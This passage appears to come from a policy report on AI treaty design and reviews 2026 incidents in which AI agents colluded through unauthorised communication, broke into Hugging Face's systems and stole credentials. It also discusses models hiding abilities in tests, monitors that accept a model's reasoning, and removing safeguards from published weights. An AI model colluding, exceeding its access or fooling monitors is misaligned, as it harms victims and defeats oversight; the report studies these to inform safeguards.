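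Supporters of the hopeful argument can reply that there were warning signs before even this attack. The agents had been communicating since May, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. Supporters can also argue that a newly trained system would start out running on its developer's chips, so the developer would have a chance to switch it off however capable it was.

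But gradual progress helps only if someone is watching for it, and OpenAI found much of this pattern only afterwards, with monitoring software it had improved using what it learned from the attack. The first messages also appeared during training, so inspectors who tested only finished models would have started too late.

#### Systems that hide their abilities

A misaligned system might deliberately perform badly on tests and behave well until it could escape. Signs of its misalignment would then appear only once the system was hard to stop.

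The 2026 incidents show that evidence from a model can mislead people even when the model is not trying to escape, though none shows a system carrying out such a long-term plan. In July Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this explanation had relied too much on what the models said, and that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. One of its new monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

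Tests of newer models are also hard to interpret. In one simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. When AISI replayed its own incident for a study published in October, newer Claude models also attacked less, but they more often said they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

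Developers can rely less on what a model says by limiting its network access and blocking dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Treaty inspectors would need to check that such controls worked, and not rely only on a model's good behaviour in tests.

#### Published models

Responders cannot shut down every copy of a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can download the weights, keep a copy offline and remove safeguards by training the model further. A government can order a website to delete the files, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes misuse harder, but AISI found in a study of published protein models that further training may undo this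 protection.

The best downloadable models are an estimated three months behind the best closed ones, but the gap may be longer for hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI estimated that gap at six to seven months. A downloadable model could therefore match the hacking ability of a model released in July 2026 by about October 2026 on the first estimate, or by early 2027 on the second. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as its agents.

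Publishing weights also helps defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained attack code. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Keeping the analysis on its own computers also protected the stolen credentials.

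Developers could give trusted defenders access to closed models, which would remove part of this advantage. Another answer is to make important computer systems strong enough to resist attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that if this worked even against a superintelligence, it would protect people whether the attack came from a criminal, a state or an accident, and would make open models much less dangerous. No one has shown that such protection is possible. Until someone does, a treaty can prevent irreversible releases only by requiring tests before publication, while one developer still controls every copy.

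Limits on chips would still help after the release of a dangerous AI system, because they would restrict how many copies people could run and how much people could improve the system. But the limits would not stop a criminal or a government from running a few copies.

#### Warnings that bring no action

Even clear warnings may not lead people to act. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May, on June 27 and in early July, but the company resumed testing on July 7. The leaders of its incident response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating.

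The larger incident produced a stronger reaction. OpenAI isolated the main model, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and began investing more in monitoring. Anthropic searched its records and introduced stricter rules for outside testing partners, changes it first set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. One of the investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but added that it "might be the last one we get".

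Governments have done less internationally. The United States and China plan to set up a channel for reporting incidents but have not defined what counts as one, so it is unclear whether either government would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A treaty could reduce the risk of inaction by specifying the first response in advance. For example, if an agent reached a network that its operators had closed to it, the developer would have to suspend the model and let outside inspectors examine the records before testing resumed. False alarms would sometimes interrupt harmless research, but a pause of a few days does much less harm than a missed escape. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop its tests by June 27, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.
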